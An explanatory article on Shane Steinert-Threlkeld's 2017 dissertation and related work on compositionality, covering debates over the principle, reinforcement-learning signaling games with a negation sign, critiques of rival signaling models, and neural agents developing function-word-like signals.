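# Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's dissertation and early work on compositionality, communication and computation

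## What new questions did the dissertation ask about compositionality?

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows what "brown" and "cow" mean, and what putting an adjective before a noun does in English, knows what "brown cow" means. Most work in semantics, the study of linguistic meaning, assumes the principle, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it amounts to and whether it is true. *Communication and Computation*, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's 2017 doctoral dissertation at Stanford University, set those arguments aside and treated composition as something speakers do when they produce and interpret sentences. Steinert-Threlkeld asked why human languages are compositional, how composition serves conversation, and how much computation it requires of a speaker.

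### The argument from new sentences

The usual argument for the principle begins with productivity, the ability to understand new sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television." Hardly anyone has heard that sentence before, yet English speakers who know the words understand it at once. Memorising whole sentences would not explain this, but knowing the words and the rules for combining their meanings would. A related argument rests on systematicity, the fact that people who can understand one sentence can also understand others built from the same pieces. Anyone who understands "dogs like cats" also understands "cats like dogs". If understanding the first sentence consists of knowing three words and a way to arrange them, understanding the second requires nothing more.

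Both arguments infer compositionality as the best explanation of an ability, so both are open to rival explanations. A hearer also knows what was said earlier in the conversation and can guess what the speaker intends, and either might directly help determine the meaning. Chess notation works somewhat like this. "Nb5" records that a knight moved to b5 but not which knight, and only a reader who has followed the game from the start can tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) points out that players can therefore read the record of a game they have never seen, even though the notation is not compositional if each line stands for one particular move. Systematicity also has exceptions. Someone can know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean without knowing what "natural selection" means.

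### Status questions

Steinert-Threlkeld gives the name "status questions" to three debates: over what the principle says, whether it is true, and whether it is empty.

The loose wording leaves open what meanings are, what counts as a part, and what "determine" means. At a minimum, Steinert-Threlkeld writes, the meaning of the whole must be a function of the meanings of the parts and their arrangement, so that the same inputs always give the same output. In symbols, write μ(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let o be any grammatical rule that builds a longer expression out of e₁, …, eₙ. Each such rule must have its own function f, the same one whichever expressions the rule combines, that satisfies

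μ(o(e₁, …, eₙ)) = f(μ(e₁), …, μ(eₙ)).

A grammatical rule joins "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul". The formula requires a matching rule that determines the meaning of the sentence from the meanings of the two pieces alone, regardless of other properties such as their sound or spelling. Exchanging a word for an exact synonym must therefore leave the meaning of the whole unchanged, and critics can look for cases where it doesn't. For example, Carla may believe that book thieves steal without believing that biblioklepts steal, even if the two terms mean the same.

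On whether the principle is true, one much-discussed case concerns the word "unless". The linguist James Higginbotham compared these sentences in 1986:

- Every student will succeed unless they goof off.
- No student will succeed unless they work hard.

Suppose "unless" means inclusive "or". The first sentence then means that every student succeeds or goofs off, which seems right. The second means that no student succeeds or works hard, so all of them are idle and all of them fail. That is wrong, since the sentence could be true of a class where everyone works hard. Higginbotham concluded that under "no", "unless" instead contributes "and not", so the sentence means that no student succeeds without working hard. A word whose contribution changes with the quantifier above it looks like a counterexample to compositionality. Steinert-Threlkeld's own summary mistakenly makes the "or" exclusive,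 which would give the second sentence a different wrong reading, on which each student succeeds if and only if they work hard.

Leslie (2008), in *"If", "Unless", and Quantification*, kept compositionality and gave up the assumption that "unless" means "or". On Leslie's account, the "unless" clause narrows the group that the quantifier covers, and the sentence combines two claims. With "every", the claims are that every student who does not goof off succeeds, and that every student who succeeds is one who did not goof off. With "no", they are that no student who fails to work hard succeeds, and that no student who succeeds is one who failed to work hard. These last two claims are equivalent, because "no A is B" means the same as "no B is A". So "unless" can have one fixed meaning and still produce a two-way condition with "every" and a one-way condition with "no", where hard work is necessary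 for success but does not guarantee it.

Leslie also adds an unpronounced element of necessity, so that the sentences cover what would happen as well as what does. The reason for adding it comes from an example about a student named Meadow, whose father has frightened the teacher into giving her an A whatever she does. Meadow likes the subject and works hard, and nobody in her class in fact succeeds without working hard. Yet "No student will succeed unless they work hard" is still false, because Meadow would succeed even if she didn't work.

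Judgments later reported in Nadathur and Lassiter's *Unless: an experimental approach* conflict with this repair. Participants saw displays of 20 red and blue marbles and were asked whether sentences such as "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" were true. On Leslie's account, a single dotted blue marble makes that sentence false. Yet 41% of responses were "true" when a fifth of the marbles of the excepted colour had dots, and 66% were when four fifths did. Participants accepted clearly false filler sentences only about 2% of the time. The mismatch was reversed for sentences with "no". Leslie's formula makes "No marble has a dot unless it is blue" true of a display without any dots, but only about 5% of responses agreed.

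What the experimenters did next supports Steinert-Threlkeld's picture of the field better than Leslie's repair does alone. When her theory, which was meant to rescue compositionality, failed, they kept compositionality and proposed another meaning for "unless". In a longer manuscript, *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, Nadathur and Lassiter argue that "unless" asserts just what "if not" asserts, but also presupposes, or takes for granted, that the main clause would not hold in every case anyway.

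Steinert-Threlkeld's second case follows the same pattern. In "Some relative of each villager and some relative of each townsman hate each other", the choice of the villager's relative must not depend on the townsman, and the choice of the townsman's relative must not depend on the villager. Standard meanings for quantifiers use one assignment of objects to variables at a time and could not capture this independence, so some took the sentence as evidence against compositionality. In 1997 Wilfrid Hodges gave a compositional treatment by evaluating sentences at sets of assignments.

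If theorists may always adjust meanings until they compose, perhaps the principle rules nothing out. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved a theorem to that effect in 1994. Start with any assignment m of meanings to expressions, however irregular. There are then new meanings μ such that, whenever s and t combine into s.t,

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The first equation makes the new meanings compositional, since applying the meaning of one part to the meaning of the other gives the meaning of the whole. The second recovers the old meaning from the new. Each new meaning is a lookup table. One row of the table for s pairs s itself with its old meaning, and each remaining row pairs the new meaning of some t with the new meaning of s.t. In the table for "high", the row for "wall" leads to a high wall and the row for "seas" leads to the open sea, so even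 an idiom is compositional. Because the tables can contain one another, and even themselves, Zadrozny uses a version of set theory that allows this.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replied that the construction sidesteps the problem. A counterexample needs two expressions that mean the same but give different results in the same context. In Zadrozny's tables no two expressions mean the same, because each table has a row for its own expression. This removes the counterexample without giving any reason to think that the two expressions differed in meaning. Westerståhl notes that one could get the same result by defining the meaning of every expression as a pair consisting of the expression itself and its old meaning. That definition is trivially compositional, but we would learn nothing about language from it.

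Zadrozny had already shown how the principle regains content if one limits the functions allowed. If people build numerals by adding a digit on the right, the value of the new numeral is ten times the old value plus the digit. If they add digits on the left, no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer, because the value the new digit contributes depends on how many digits follow it. For example, the 3 contributes thirty in 37 and three hundred in 345. Steinert-Threlkeld similarly concludes that compositionality constrains a theory of meaning only together with independent demands from syntax and semantics.

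### Does the principle's security license new questions?

When compositionality conflicts with a view about what some word means or how some sentence is built, semanticists usually revise the view. Steinert-Threlkeld infers from this that semanticists will keep some version of the principle, and that it is time to ask other questions about it. The logician Johan van Benthem, the dissertation's main advisor, recalled that he and his colleagues were already joking in the early 1990s about a moratorium on discussions of compositionality.

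The pattern is real but has exceptions. The November 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still lists theorists of belief reports who abandon compositionality but keep rules that work through a sentence step by step. Higginbotham (2002), in *Some Consequences of Compositionality*, calls the principle "apparently false" when taken to extremes, but defends it as a requirement that meaning be computed locally. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer Westerståhl by arguing that a theory can systematically relate the meanings of wholes and parts without being compositional.

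A larger problem is that a working hypothesis can be secure without being true. Researchers may adopt one because it is simple, and build a successful theory in which it explains nothing. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this has happened in semantics. Janssen, in *Compositionality*, treats the principle as a rule of method rather than a testable claim. This matters because Steinert-Threlkeld's first question is why natural languages are compositional, and the dissertation assumes that they are. If languages counted as compositional only because theorists keep adjusting meanings until they compose, the explanation would lie in how theorists work rather than in human prehistory.

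The question rests on the older evidence for compositionality, people's ability to understand new sentences from familiar parts. Steinert-Threlkeld relies on this evidence in holding that the principle reflects basic properties of linguistic competence. The principle can have exceptions. Ray Jackendoff has estimated that English has about twenty-five thousand idioms, such as "kick the bucket", but we would still want to know why the rest of the language is compositional. The evidence is also open to dispute. The encyclopedia's current list of challenges includes large language models, which handle new sentences too. If they do so without composing meanings, productivity alone does not establish compositionality, and research on how they do it continues. The new questions are therefore legitimate, but more because of productivity and systematicity than because of semanticists' habits.

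### Three scales, three methods

Debates about the status of compositionality treat it as a mathematical property of an abstract symbol system. Steinert-Threlkeld proposes a procedural perspective, which treats it as an ability speakers exercise when they produce and interpret sentences, and asks one question at each of three scales.

At the scale of the species, Steinert-Threlkeld asks why natural languages are compositional at all, when complex expressions with composed meanings seem so rare among other animals. The dissertation approaches this question with computer simulations of signaling games, in which a sender and a receiver learn to coordinate on the meanings of signals. At the scale of a small conversation, Steinert-Threlkeld uses logic and formal semantics to ask what role composition plays in communication, given that what a sentence contributes to longer sentences may differ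 from what a speaker asserts with it. At the scale of the individual speaker, the question is what procedure could check whether a sentence such as "most students take at least three classes" is true, and whether combining two quantifiers makes the checking harder. Steinert-Threlkeld studies this with automata, the simple abstract machines of theoretical computer science.

According to its abstract, the dissertation answers new questions "rather than advancing a central thesis", and each chapter can be read on its own. Only the signaling chapter explains compositionality as a response to a pressure, the need to communicate about many different situations. The automata chapter is about how much computation it takes to compose meanings, which is a separate question from why languages came to do so.

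### Origins

Steinert-Threlkeld submitted the dissertation to Stanford's philosophy department in June 2017. Stanford's library record lists van Benthem, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and Brian Skyrms as advisors. According to the acknowledgements, Potts taught the courses in semantics and pragmatics, Icard became a co-author, and Skyrms introduced Steinert-Threlkeld to signaling games. Steinert-Threlkeld found the games' explanations of how signals acquire meaning elegant, but they left out the richer meanings that semanticists study, and this mismatch prompted much of the later work. The Institute for Logic, Language and Computation in Amsterdam also issued the dissertation in its series, which is why the Amsterdam repository labels it a University of Amsterdam thesis.

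Much of the dissertation had appeared before. Most of the signaling chapter was published in 2016 as "Compositional Signaling in a Complex World" in the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information*. The chapter on assertion grew out of papers written with Peter Hawke in 2015 and 2016, though its argument and final logical system are new. The automata chapter reworks papers from 2013 to 2016, some written with Icard. Steinert-Threlkeld left Stanford for a postdoctoral position at the Amsterdam institute, to continue working with Jakub Szymanik, a collaborator since 2012 on topics related to the automata chapter.

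## When does a compositional language help simple agents learn to communicate?

Steinert-Threlkeld argues that we can't explain why human languages are compositional just by saying that understanding new sentences was useful to our ancestors. Running at fifty miles an hour would also have been useful, but humans never evolved the ability. Natural selection can only favour variants that some members of a population already have. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1932 that a sufficiently powerful breeder might produce people with the intellect of Shakespeare and the stature of the boxer Primo Carnera, but could not produce angels until suitable mutations appeared.

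An evolutionary explanation therefore also has to show how compositional language could have come about. Evidence of how it actually did is scarce, so Steinert-Threlkeld looks for a possible route, using learners so simple that our distant ancestors could plausibly have learned the same way. He asks whether such learners communicate better with a compositional language or with a list of unrelated signals. The work began with a paper on function words, such as "not", for a workshop scheduled for August 2014 in Tübingen (Perrussel 2014). The full study followed in *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (2016).

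### Learning with urns

David Lewis introduced signaling games in 1969 to explain how the meanings of words could be conventional. In the smallest version, the Lewis game, the world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state. The signals mean nothing at first. The players win every time if they use A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse, so which code they end up with is a matter of convention.

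Lewis assumed that the players reason about each other. Brian Skyrms and others later showed that trial and error can be enough. Under Roth–Erev reinforcement learning, players make each choice with a probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. We can picture each choice as drawing a ball from an urn. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls labelled with signals, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls labelled with acts. Each urn starts with one ball of each kind.

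*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, gives an example of a first round. The state is 2, the sender draws an A from urn 2, and the receiver draws a 2 from urn A. They win, so each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. The sender's urn 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, which raises the chance of sending A in state 2 from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of answering A with act 2 rises by the same amount. If they had lost, the urns would not have changed.

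The communicative success rate is the probability that the act fits the state, given what is in the urns:

π = Σₛ P(s) Σₘ σ(m | s) ρ(aₛ | m).

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, σ(m | s) is the probability that the sender sends m in that state, and ρ(aₛ | m) is the probability that the receiver answers m with the act that fits s. In the example, the first win raises the success rate from 1/2 to 37/72, or about 0.514. The players do better in state 2 but slightly worse in state 1, because the receiver is now more likely to choose act 2 on hearing A. After 300 rounds the average success rate is about 0.9. Argiento and colleagues proved that the players converge to one of the two perfect codes with probability 1, and that both codes are equally likely.

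This kind of learning demands very little of the players, who need not know that they are playing a game with anyone. Steinert-Threlkeld adds that dopamine neurons in primate brains appear to carry out a similar procedure, citing research from 1997.

With more states, success is no longer guaranteed. If there are three states and three signals, A, B and C, the players may come to use A for both state 1 and state 2, and both B and C for state 3. On hearing A, the receiver can only guess, so the players succeed two-thirds of the time. The sender cannot fix this alone by switching to B in state 2, because the receiver answers B with act 3. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that Roth–Erev learners settle on flawed codes like this with positive probability.

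### A sign for "not"

All the signals so far are single words. Steinert-Threlkeld introduces composition with an example about vervet monkeys. In the classic account, vervets bark at leopards, cough at eagles and chutter at snakes. Other vervets climb a tree when they hear a bark, look up when they hear a cough and look down when they hear a chutter. In the example, one vervet has run up a tree, and another on the ground knows that there is no leopard. The second monkey could invent a new call for "no leopard", or it could produce something like "no bark" and rely on the others' knowledge of what a bark means.

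Nobody has observed vervets doing this, and even the classic account is now in doubt. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) confirmed that the alarm calls for the three predators differ acoustically, but noted that vervets make similar calls during aggression. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* says that the one-to-one links between calls and predators "have mostly dissolved".

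Campbell's monkeys provide a closer parallel in the wild. They sometimes put a low "boom" before an alarm call, and *Different Approaches to Meaning in Primate Gestural and Vocal Communication* reports that they use the combination in less dangerous situations, such as when a tree falls. *Campbell's Monkeys Use Affixation to Alter Call Meaning* (Ouattara, Lemasson and Zuberbühler, 2009) found that the monkeys also use a suffix, "-oo", which turns a specific eagle alarm into a call for any disturbance in the trees. Although neither addition means "not", they suggest that a monkey can use one sound to modify the meaning of another, which makes a model with a single modifying sign less far-fetched.

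The Negation game has 2n states and 2n matching acts. A minimal negation f pairs every state with a different state, and no two states with the same one. For the vervets, n is 3, and f pairs the presence of each predator with its absence. The sender has n basic signals and a negation sign, ¬, that can go in front of any of them, which gives 2n messages, one for each state. Without the sign, the players could tell at most half the states apart, so their success rate could not exceed 0.5, as Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020) point out in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*.

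The sender still has one urn for each state, but each urn now contains balls for the n basic signals and for the negation sign. When the state is "no leopard", for example, the sender draws from the "no leopard" urn. If a basic signal comes out, the sender sends it. If the negation sign comes out, the sender draws a basic signal, perhaps "bark", from the "leopard" urn and sends "¬bark".

The receiver has urns only for the basic signals. On hearing "bark", the receiver draws an act from the "bark" urn and performs it. On hearing "¬bark", the receiver draws from the same urn but performs the opposite act. If the draw is the act for a leopard, the receiver does whatever suits the absence of a leopard. In symbols,

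ρ(f(a) | ¬m) = ρ(a | m).

The receiver's response to the whole message depends on its response to the message's part. The rules guarantee this, but *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) reports doubts about whether receivers in other signaling models treat the parts of a message as meaningful.

When "¬bark" succeeds, the players reinforce every draw that led to it. The sender adds a negation ball to the "no leopard" urn and a "bark" ball to the "leopard" urn. The receiver adds a ball for the leopard act to the "bark" urn, even though it performed the opposite act. A successful round about the absence of leopards therefore also teaches both players to associate "bark" with leopards, which would not happen if the two signals were unrelated.

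### The experiment

Steinert-Threlkeld compared this game with one that has the same 2n states but uses 2n unrelated single signals. For each n from 2 to 8, 100 simulated pairs played each game for 10,000 rounds, starting with one ball of each kind. The table gives their average success rates at the end.

| n | States | Unstructured signals | With negation | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
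| 2 | 4 | .914 | .851 | Unstructured |
| 3 | 6 | .863 | .816 | Unstructured |
| 4 | 8 | .819 | .786 | Unstructured |
| 5 | 10 | .758 | .746 | Neither |
| 6 | 12 | .699 | .706 | Neither |
| 7 | 14 | .617 | .661 | Negation |
| 8 | 16 | .506 | .605 | Negation |

Composition lowered the agents' success rate in the small worlds and raised it in the large ones. The difference between the two success rates rose almost linearly with n (r = 0.966). That correlation is based on only seven average differences, covering 4 to 16 states, so it doesn't show whether the trend continues outside that range.

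The advantage is also only relative, since success falls in both games as the number of states grows. Players with the negation sign do better in the larger worlds because their success falls more slowly. With 16 states, they still succeed only about three times in five. That is far better than random guessing, which would succeed one time in sixteen, and better than the success rate of 0.5 that they could reach without the sign.

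The advantage may switch sides because negation leaves the players less to learn. The dissertation does not count what they must learn, but we can do so from the rules. Each kind of ball in each urn is a weight that the players have to adjust. With unstructured signals, the sender has 2n urns with 2n kinds of ball in each, and so does the receiver, for a total of 8n² weights. With negation, the sender has 2n urns with n + 1 kinds of ball in each, and the receiver has n urns with 2n kinds, for a total of 4n² + 2n. At n = 2, there are 32 weights without negation and 20 with it. At n = 8, there are 512 and 272.

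So negation reduces the number of weights much more in a large world. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the players with negation also have fewer weights at n = 2, where they do significantly worse. Composition must also have a disadvantage, and part of it is probably that a negated message needs three correct draws, while a single signal needs two. If each draw were correct 95% of the time, a single signal would succeed in about 90% of rounds and a negated message in about 86%. Players with negation must also settle which state in each opposite pair gets the basic signal, which players with unrelated signals don't have to do.

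With four states, each state comes up about 2,500 times in 10,000 rounds, which may be enough practice to learn every signal separately. With sixteen states, each comes up about 625 times, so lessons that carry over from one state to another become more valuable. This would explain the switch, but the experiment did not vary the number of weights, the number of draws and the amount of practice separately. Steinert-Threlkeld also kept the runs fairly short so that differences in learning speed would show. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether negation leads to better codes in the long run or only helps the players reach good ones sooner.

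### Learning what the sign means

In the Negation game, as Todd and colleagues note, both players know from the start which sign is the negation sign and what it does. In their own later game, the players have to learn which signal is the negation sign. In his second study, Steinert-Threlkeld asks whether players can learn what the sign does.

The players in this study already have a perfect code for half of the states, one from each opposite pair. They can signal the presence of each predator, for instance, but not its absence. The sender can now also put a new sign in front of any basic signal, and no rule says when to do so. The receiver has an extra urn for the new sign, with three kinds of ball:

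- Ignore the sign, and respond to "¬bark" as to "bark".
- Treat the sign as a new word, and respond to it with one fixed act, whatever basic signal follows.
- Treat the sign as negation, and perform the opposite of the act for the basic signal.

Steinert-Threlkeld proves that if the fixed act in the new-word reading suits a state that already has a basic signal, then with probability 1 the receiver's probability of choosing negation converges to 1 and the sender learns to send "¬bark" exactly when there is no leopard. Under this condition, the sign could be a second word for "leopard", for example, but not a word for "no leopard".

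The proof depends on the other two readings always failing. The sender uses the sign only for states that have no signal yet, so a receiver who ignores it performs an act for one of the old states and fails. Under the condition, a receiver who treats the sign as a new word also fails. Only reading the sign as negation can lead to the right act, and once the receiver does so, "¬bark" is the only message that works for "no leopard". The proof then applies A. W. Beggs's 2005 theorem that Roth–Erev learners eventually give up any strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does.

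That last step has a small gap. If the sender always attached the sign to the wrong basic signal, all three readings would earn nothing, so negation does not strictly dominate the other two. But the result also follows directly from the urns. Only negation balls can earn a reward in the receiver's urn for the sign, and only "¬bark" balls can in the sender's "no leopard" urn. The number of other balls in these urns never grows, so the chance of success never falls, the players keep winning from time to time, and the share of the right balls approaches 1.

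The theorem does not specify how long this takes, so Steinert-Threlkeld also ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each n from 2 to 8. When the condition held, average success ranged from .995 at n = 2 to .855 at n = 8, and the receiver chose negation with a probability of at least .991 for every n. When the condition failed, success ranged from .904 down to .701, and the probability of choosing negation varied between .666 and .922. In those runs, the receiver was sometimes rewarded for reading the sign as a new word. If it takes the sign to mean "no leopard", every message containing the sign succeeds when there is no leopard, which can reinforce the mistaken reading. Steinert-Threlkeld takes the lower figures as some reason to doubt that the theorem holds without its condition.

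Players learned quickly, but the task was small. Players who can already signal half the states perfectly start with a success rate of at least 0.5. The receiver knows all the basic words, knows which states are opposites, and has only three readings to choose from, one of which is correct. The study shows that simple learners can pick out negation from a short list, but not that they could invent the idea of a word that modifies other words. It also gives no convergence proof for the original Negation game, although Todd and colleagues credit Steinert-Threlkeld with proofs for both games. The evidence that players learn the original game comes from the simulations.

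### A possible pressure towards composition

Steinert-Threlkeld concludes that the need to communicate about many situations is one pressure that could have favoured compositional language. The model doesn't include reproduction or selection, so this conclusion also requires assuming that individuals who found it easier to learn to communicate had more surviving offspring.

The same results suggest why compositionality is rare among other animals. A species that only needs to warn of a few predators would do better with a separate call for each. Steinert-Threlkeld expects that richer languages, with words like "and" or phrases inside phrases, would help only in still more complex worlds, but did not test this. The crossover at around 12 states may well depend on the learning rule and the length of the runs, so it does not establish a threshold for real species.

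It is also less clear than it once seemed that compositionality is rare among animals. *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* describes chimpanzees combining an alarm call with a call that summons others, and compares this with similar combinations in Japanese tits and pied babblers. These animals may just be conveying both meanings at once, "threat" and "come here", without one call modifying the other as a negation sign would. If so, the explanation could still apply to words like "not".

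According to *Biology and Compositionality*, an evolutionary account of human language has to explain how composition could arise from non-compositional communication, why selection would favour it if it is an adaptation, and why it is rare. The signaling study offers possible answers to the last two questions. Steinert-Threlkeld says the study identifies an advantage of compositional signaling but does not explain how such signaling emerged.

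## Do the agents in these models really understand the parts of a signal?

In the dissertation, Steinert-Threlkeld compares the Negation game with three earlier attempts by other researchers to model how compositional signaling emerges. None of the three models has a function word like "not", which modifies the meaning of another word. A more basic doubt about some of these models is whether the receiver treats a signal as having parts at all.

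### Three rival models

In 1999 Martin Nowak and David Krakauer modelled natural selection among speakers who talk about two objects and two properties, which make four combinations. Speakers can use a separate word for each combination, or join a word for the object to a word for the property. Nowak and Krakauer showed that the only evolutionarily stable strategies are always using the separate words and always using the phrases, and that their model evolves towards the phrases. Steinert-Threlkeld objects that they compare two ready-made languages without asking which one learners would reach more easily.

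Jeffrey Barrett's games have two senders and one receiver. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, David Freeborn illustrates the smallest one with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. Each sender sees the outfit but has only two signals. If one sender learns to signal "dress" or "suit" and the other "red" or "blue", the receiver can identify the outfit from the two signals together. All three players learn by reinforcement. In *Hierarchical Models for the Evolution of Compositional Language*, Barrett, Skyrms and Cochran (2018) report that about 73% of simulated runs of this game reach a success rate above 0.8.

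Michael Franke objected in 2014 that nothing justifies calling the receiver's behaviour compositional. The receiver has one urn for each pair of signals, and what it learns from "red dress" has no effect on its urn for "blue dress". It may have learned the four pairs as if they were four unrelated words.

In Franke's own model, players who succeed with one signal also reinforce similar signals in similar states and weaken the competing choices. Players who have only used the signals A and B are then more likely to choose AB than any other signal when they first meet the combined state AB. Steinert-Threlkeld replies that AB is formally just another single signal, which the model stipulates to be similar to A and B. The probability of sending AB in the right state also never rises above one half.

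### Losing one word

LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, turned Franke's objection into a calculation. The information that a message m carries about a state s is

log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)],

which measures in bits how far the message raises the probability of that state. Each of the four outfits has a probability of 1/4. "Red dress" raises the probability of one of them to 1, so it carries 2 bits. "Dress" alone raises the probability of two of them to 1/2, so it carries 1 bit.

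Suppose the colour sender forgets the word "red" and uses "rouge" instead. A receiver that understands "dress" should still be able to rule out the suits when it hears "rouge dress". But Barrett's receiver has no urn for "dress". It needs a new urn for the whole message, with one ball for each act, so it guesses among all four outfits and the message carries no information. LaCroix concludes that the signals are compositional for the senders but not for the receiver.

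Freeborn simulated this change after 50,000 rounds of play. The colour sender uses "rouge" in half the rounds, so if "dress" and "suit" kept their meanings, the average information per round should fall by half a bit, from 2 bits to 1.5. In the simulation, Barrett's receiver lost almost a whole bit.

LaCroix infers that combining signals cannot by itself produce compositionality in these games. Freeborn accepts the criticism of the standard receiver but attributes the problem to the receiver's urns, and proposes two receivers that can learn about the parts of a signal.

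The minimalist receiver has an urn for each single signal. After a success with "red dress", it adds a red-dress ball to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. If it chose acts by drawing from the two urns pooled together, it would be right only half the time, because the "red" urn also contains red suits and the "dress" urn also contains blue dresses. Freeborn therefore has it choose each act with a probability proportional to exp(x/T), where x is the support for the act and a lower T makes the receiver favour the best-supported act more strongly. Suppose the pooled urns give support of 1/2 to the red dress, 1/4 each to the red suit and the blue dress, and none to the blue suit. With T = 0.05, the receiver chooses the red dress about 99% of the time. In the simulation, this receiver lost only about half a bit of information when "rouge" replaced "red".

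The generalist receiver keeps records for single signals and for whole messages. It reaches a perfect code as often as the standard receiver, because it still chooses acts based on the whole message. How much information it loses when "rouge" is introduced depends on a further rule. It loses almost a bit if it treats every message containing the new word as wholly unknown, and about half a bit if it assumes that the new word doesn't change what it learns from "dress".

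These two versions of the generalist have learned the same things before the change, so the test partly measures how the modeller tells a receiver to handle unfamiliar messages. Even Barrett's receiver could pass if it filled the new "rouge dress" urn with balls from its "red dress" and "blue dress" urns. But it would have to recognise that the three messages share a part, and nothing in the standard model lets it do so. The same issue may explain a disagreement about Franke's models. LaCroix holds that spill-over learning fails the test because it changes how the players learn but not the structure of the game. Freeborn counts Franke's 2016 model as a failure but his 2014 model as a success, although both use spill-over.

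### Does the objection apply to the Negation game?

Neither LaCroix nor Freeborn says that this objection defeats Steinert-Threlkeld's 2016 model. LaCroix says that much of the model's structure is built in, but adds that Steinert-Threlkeld was asking why compositional signals might arise more than how. Freeborn includes the model among those whose receivers seem at first to learn compositional meanings, but does not list it among those the objection defeats.

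The receiver in the Negation game responds to "¬bark" by drawing from its "bark" urn, so whatever it has learned about "bark" carries over to "¬bark". But Steinert-Threlkeld wrote this rule into the game, so the remaining objection is that the players never had to discover composition.

His second study, where the receiver has to work out what the new sign does, is closer to Freeborn's test. Suppose the receiver knows "bark" and hears it for the first time with the new sign in front. If the sign's urn holds one ball for each of the three readings, the receiver keeps part of what it knew, because at least two times in three it will choose one of the two acts that concern leopards.

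But the test works poorly for function words. Freeborn notes that someone who hears "red" with an unknown word that is equally likely to mean "yes" or "not" may learn nothing about the colour. The receiver in the Negation game learns something only because the model treats the presence and absence of each predator as separate, mutually exclusive states, so even a half-understood message about leopards rules out every state that concerns eagles or snakes.

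### Trivial and nontrivial compositionality

In *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (2020), Steinert-Threlkeld used the term "nontrivial compositionality" for what he had found missing from the rival models. A communication system is trivially compositional if the meaning of a complex signal is always just the conjunction of its parts' meanings. For example, "red dress" applies to anything that is both red and a dress. In nontrivial composition, one part modifies the meaning of another. On one analysis, the suffix "-oo" in the calls of Campbell's monkeys does this, because it weakens the alarm it attaches to and doesn't convey anything on its own.

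A language can have nontrivial composition without function words, even though function words need it. "Skillful" is a content word, but it doesn't contribute a fixed property that we can add to "cook". If Jakub is a skillful rock climber and also a cook, he may still be a terrible cook.

Steinert-Threlkeld also proved that a model can produce only trivial composition if it makes three assumptions:

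- The players communicate about a fixed set of states.
- Perfect communication means identifying the true state.
- Every message has the same number of parts, each from a fixed set of signals.

Let g(m) be the state that the receiver infers from a message m with k parts, and let Sᵢ(m) be the set of states in which the sender uses the i-th part of m. If communication is perfect, then

{g(m)} = S₁(m) ∩ … ∩ Sₖ(m).

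The states in the intersection are exactly those for which the sender sends the whole of m. If there were two such states, the receiver could not tell them apart and communication would not be perfect. So there is only one, and it is the one the receiver infers.

The equation holds for every perfect code that meets the assumptions, even one that pairs messages with states at random. It therefore describes how messages match states, but not how the receiver works out the answer. Barrett's receiver, for example, satisfies the equation while treating "red dress" as an unanalysed whole.

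The theorem doesn't apply to the Negation game because some of the game's messages have one part and others have two. But this exception disappears if we add a "yes" sign in front of every plain signal, so that all messages have two parts. "Bark" now occurs both when there is a leopard and when there isn't, and "¬" occurs whenever the message is about an absence. "¬bark" is then the conjunction of "about leopards" and "absent", and the same game counts as trivially compositional. Whether "¬" modifies "bark" thus depends on what the receiver does with it. This supports the dissertation's procedural perspective but makes the distinction hard to apply to a code alone.

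### Function words in neural networks

The dissertation proposed using neural networks as players in future signaling games. In *Paying Attention to Function Words*, Steinert-Threlkeld (2019) carried out a version of this plan, with an experiment that drops the assumption of a fixed set of states. The 2020 paper reports the same experiment.

In the Extremity Game, the sender and receiver both see a set of objects, such as circles that differ in size and shade. Each object is an extreme in some property, such as the largest or the darkest. The sender knows which object is the target and sends two signals. The first signal has as many options as there are properties, and the second has two. The receiver sees the objects in a different order and must pick the target. Because the objects change from round to round, the same circle may be the largest in one round and the smallest in another. A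 good code could use the first signal for "size" or "shade" and the second for "most" or "least".

Steinert-Threlkeld tried two receivers. The basic receiver takes in all the objects and both signals at once. The attentional receiver uses the first signal and the objects to choose one property. It then chooses an object based only on the second signal and the objects' values for that property. He trained ten pairs of networks for each condition, using a method that makes successful choices more likely, and tested them on 5,000 new games.

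| Properties | Objects | Random guessing | Basic receiver | Attentional receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | .500 | .975 | .959 |
| 2 | 4 | .250 | .985 | .964 |
| 3 | 6 | .167 | .731 | .697 |

With the basic receiver, the players communicated well about one or two properties but did not develop a function word. For example, the sender changed both signals between the largest and the smallest circle, so neither signal meant "size". Steinert-Threlkeld suggests that changing both may help the receiver, because the largest and smallest objects differ more from each other numerically than from the other objects.

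With the attentional receiver, the players did develop codes in which the first signal identified the property and the second indicated whether the object had the highest or lowest value. The second signal worked like "most" or "least", since it picked out an object only in combination with a property. With three properties, many pairs reached about 88% success, but others did much worse.

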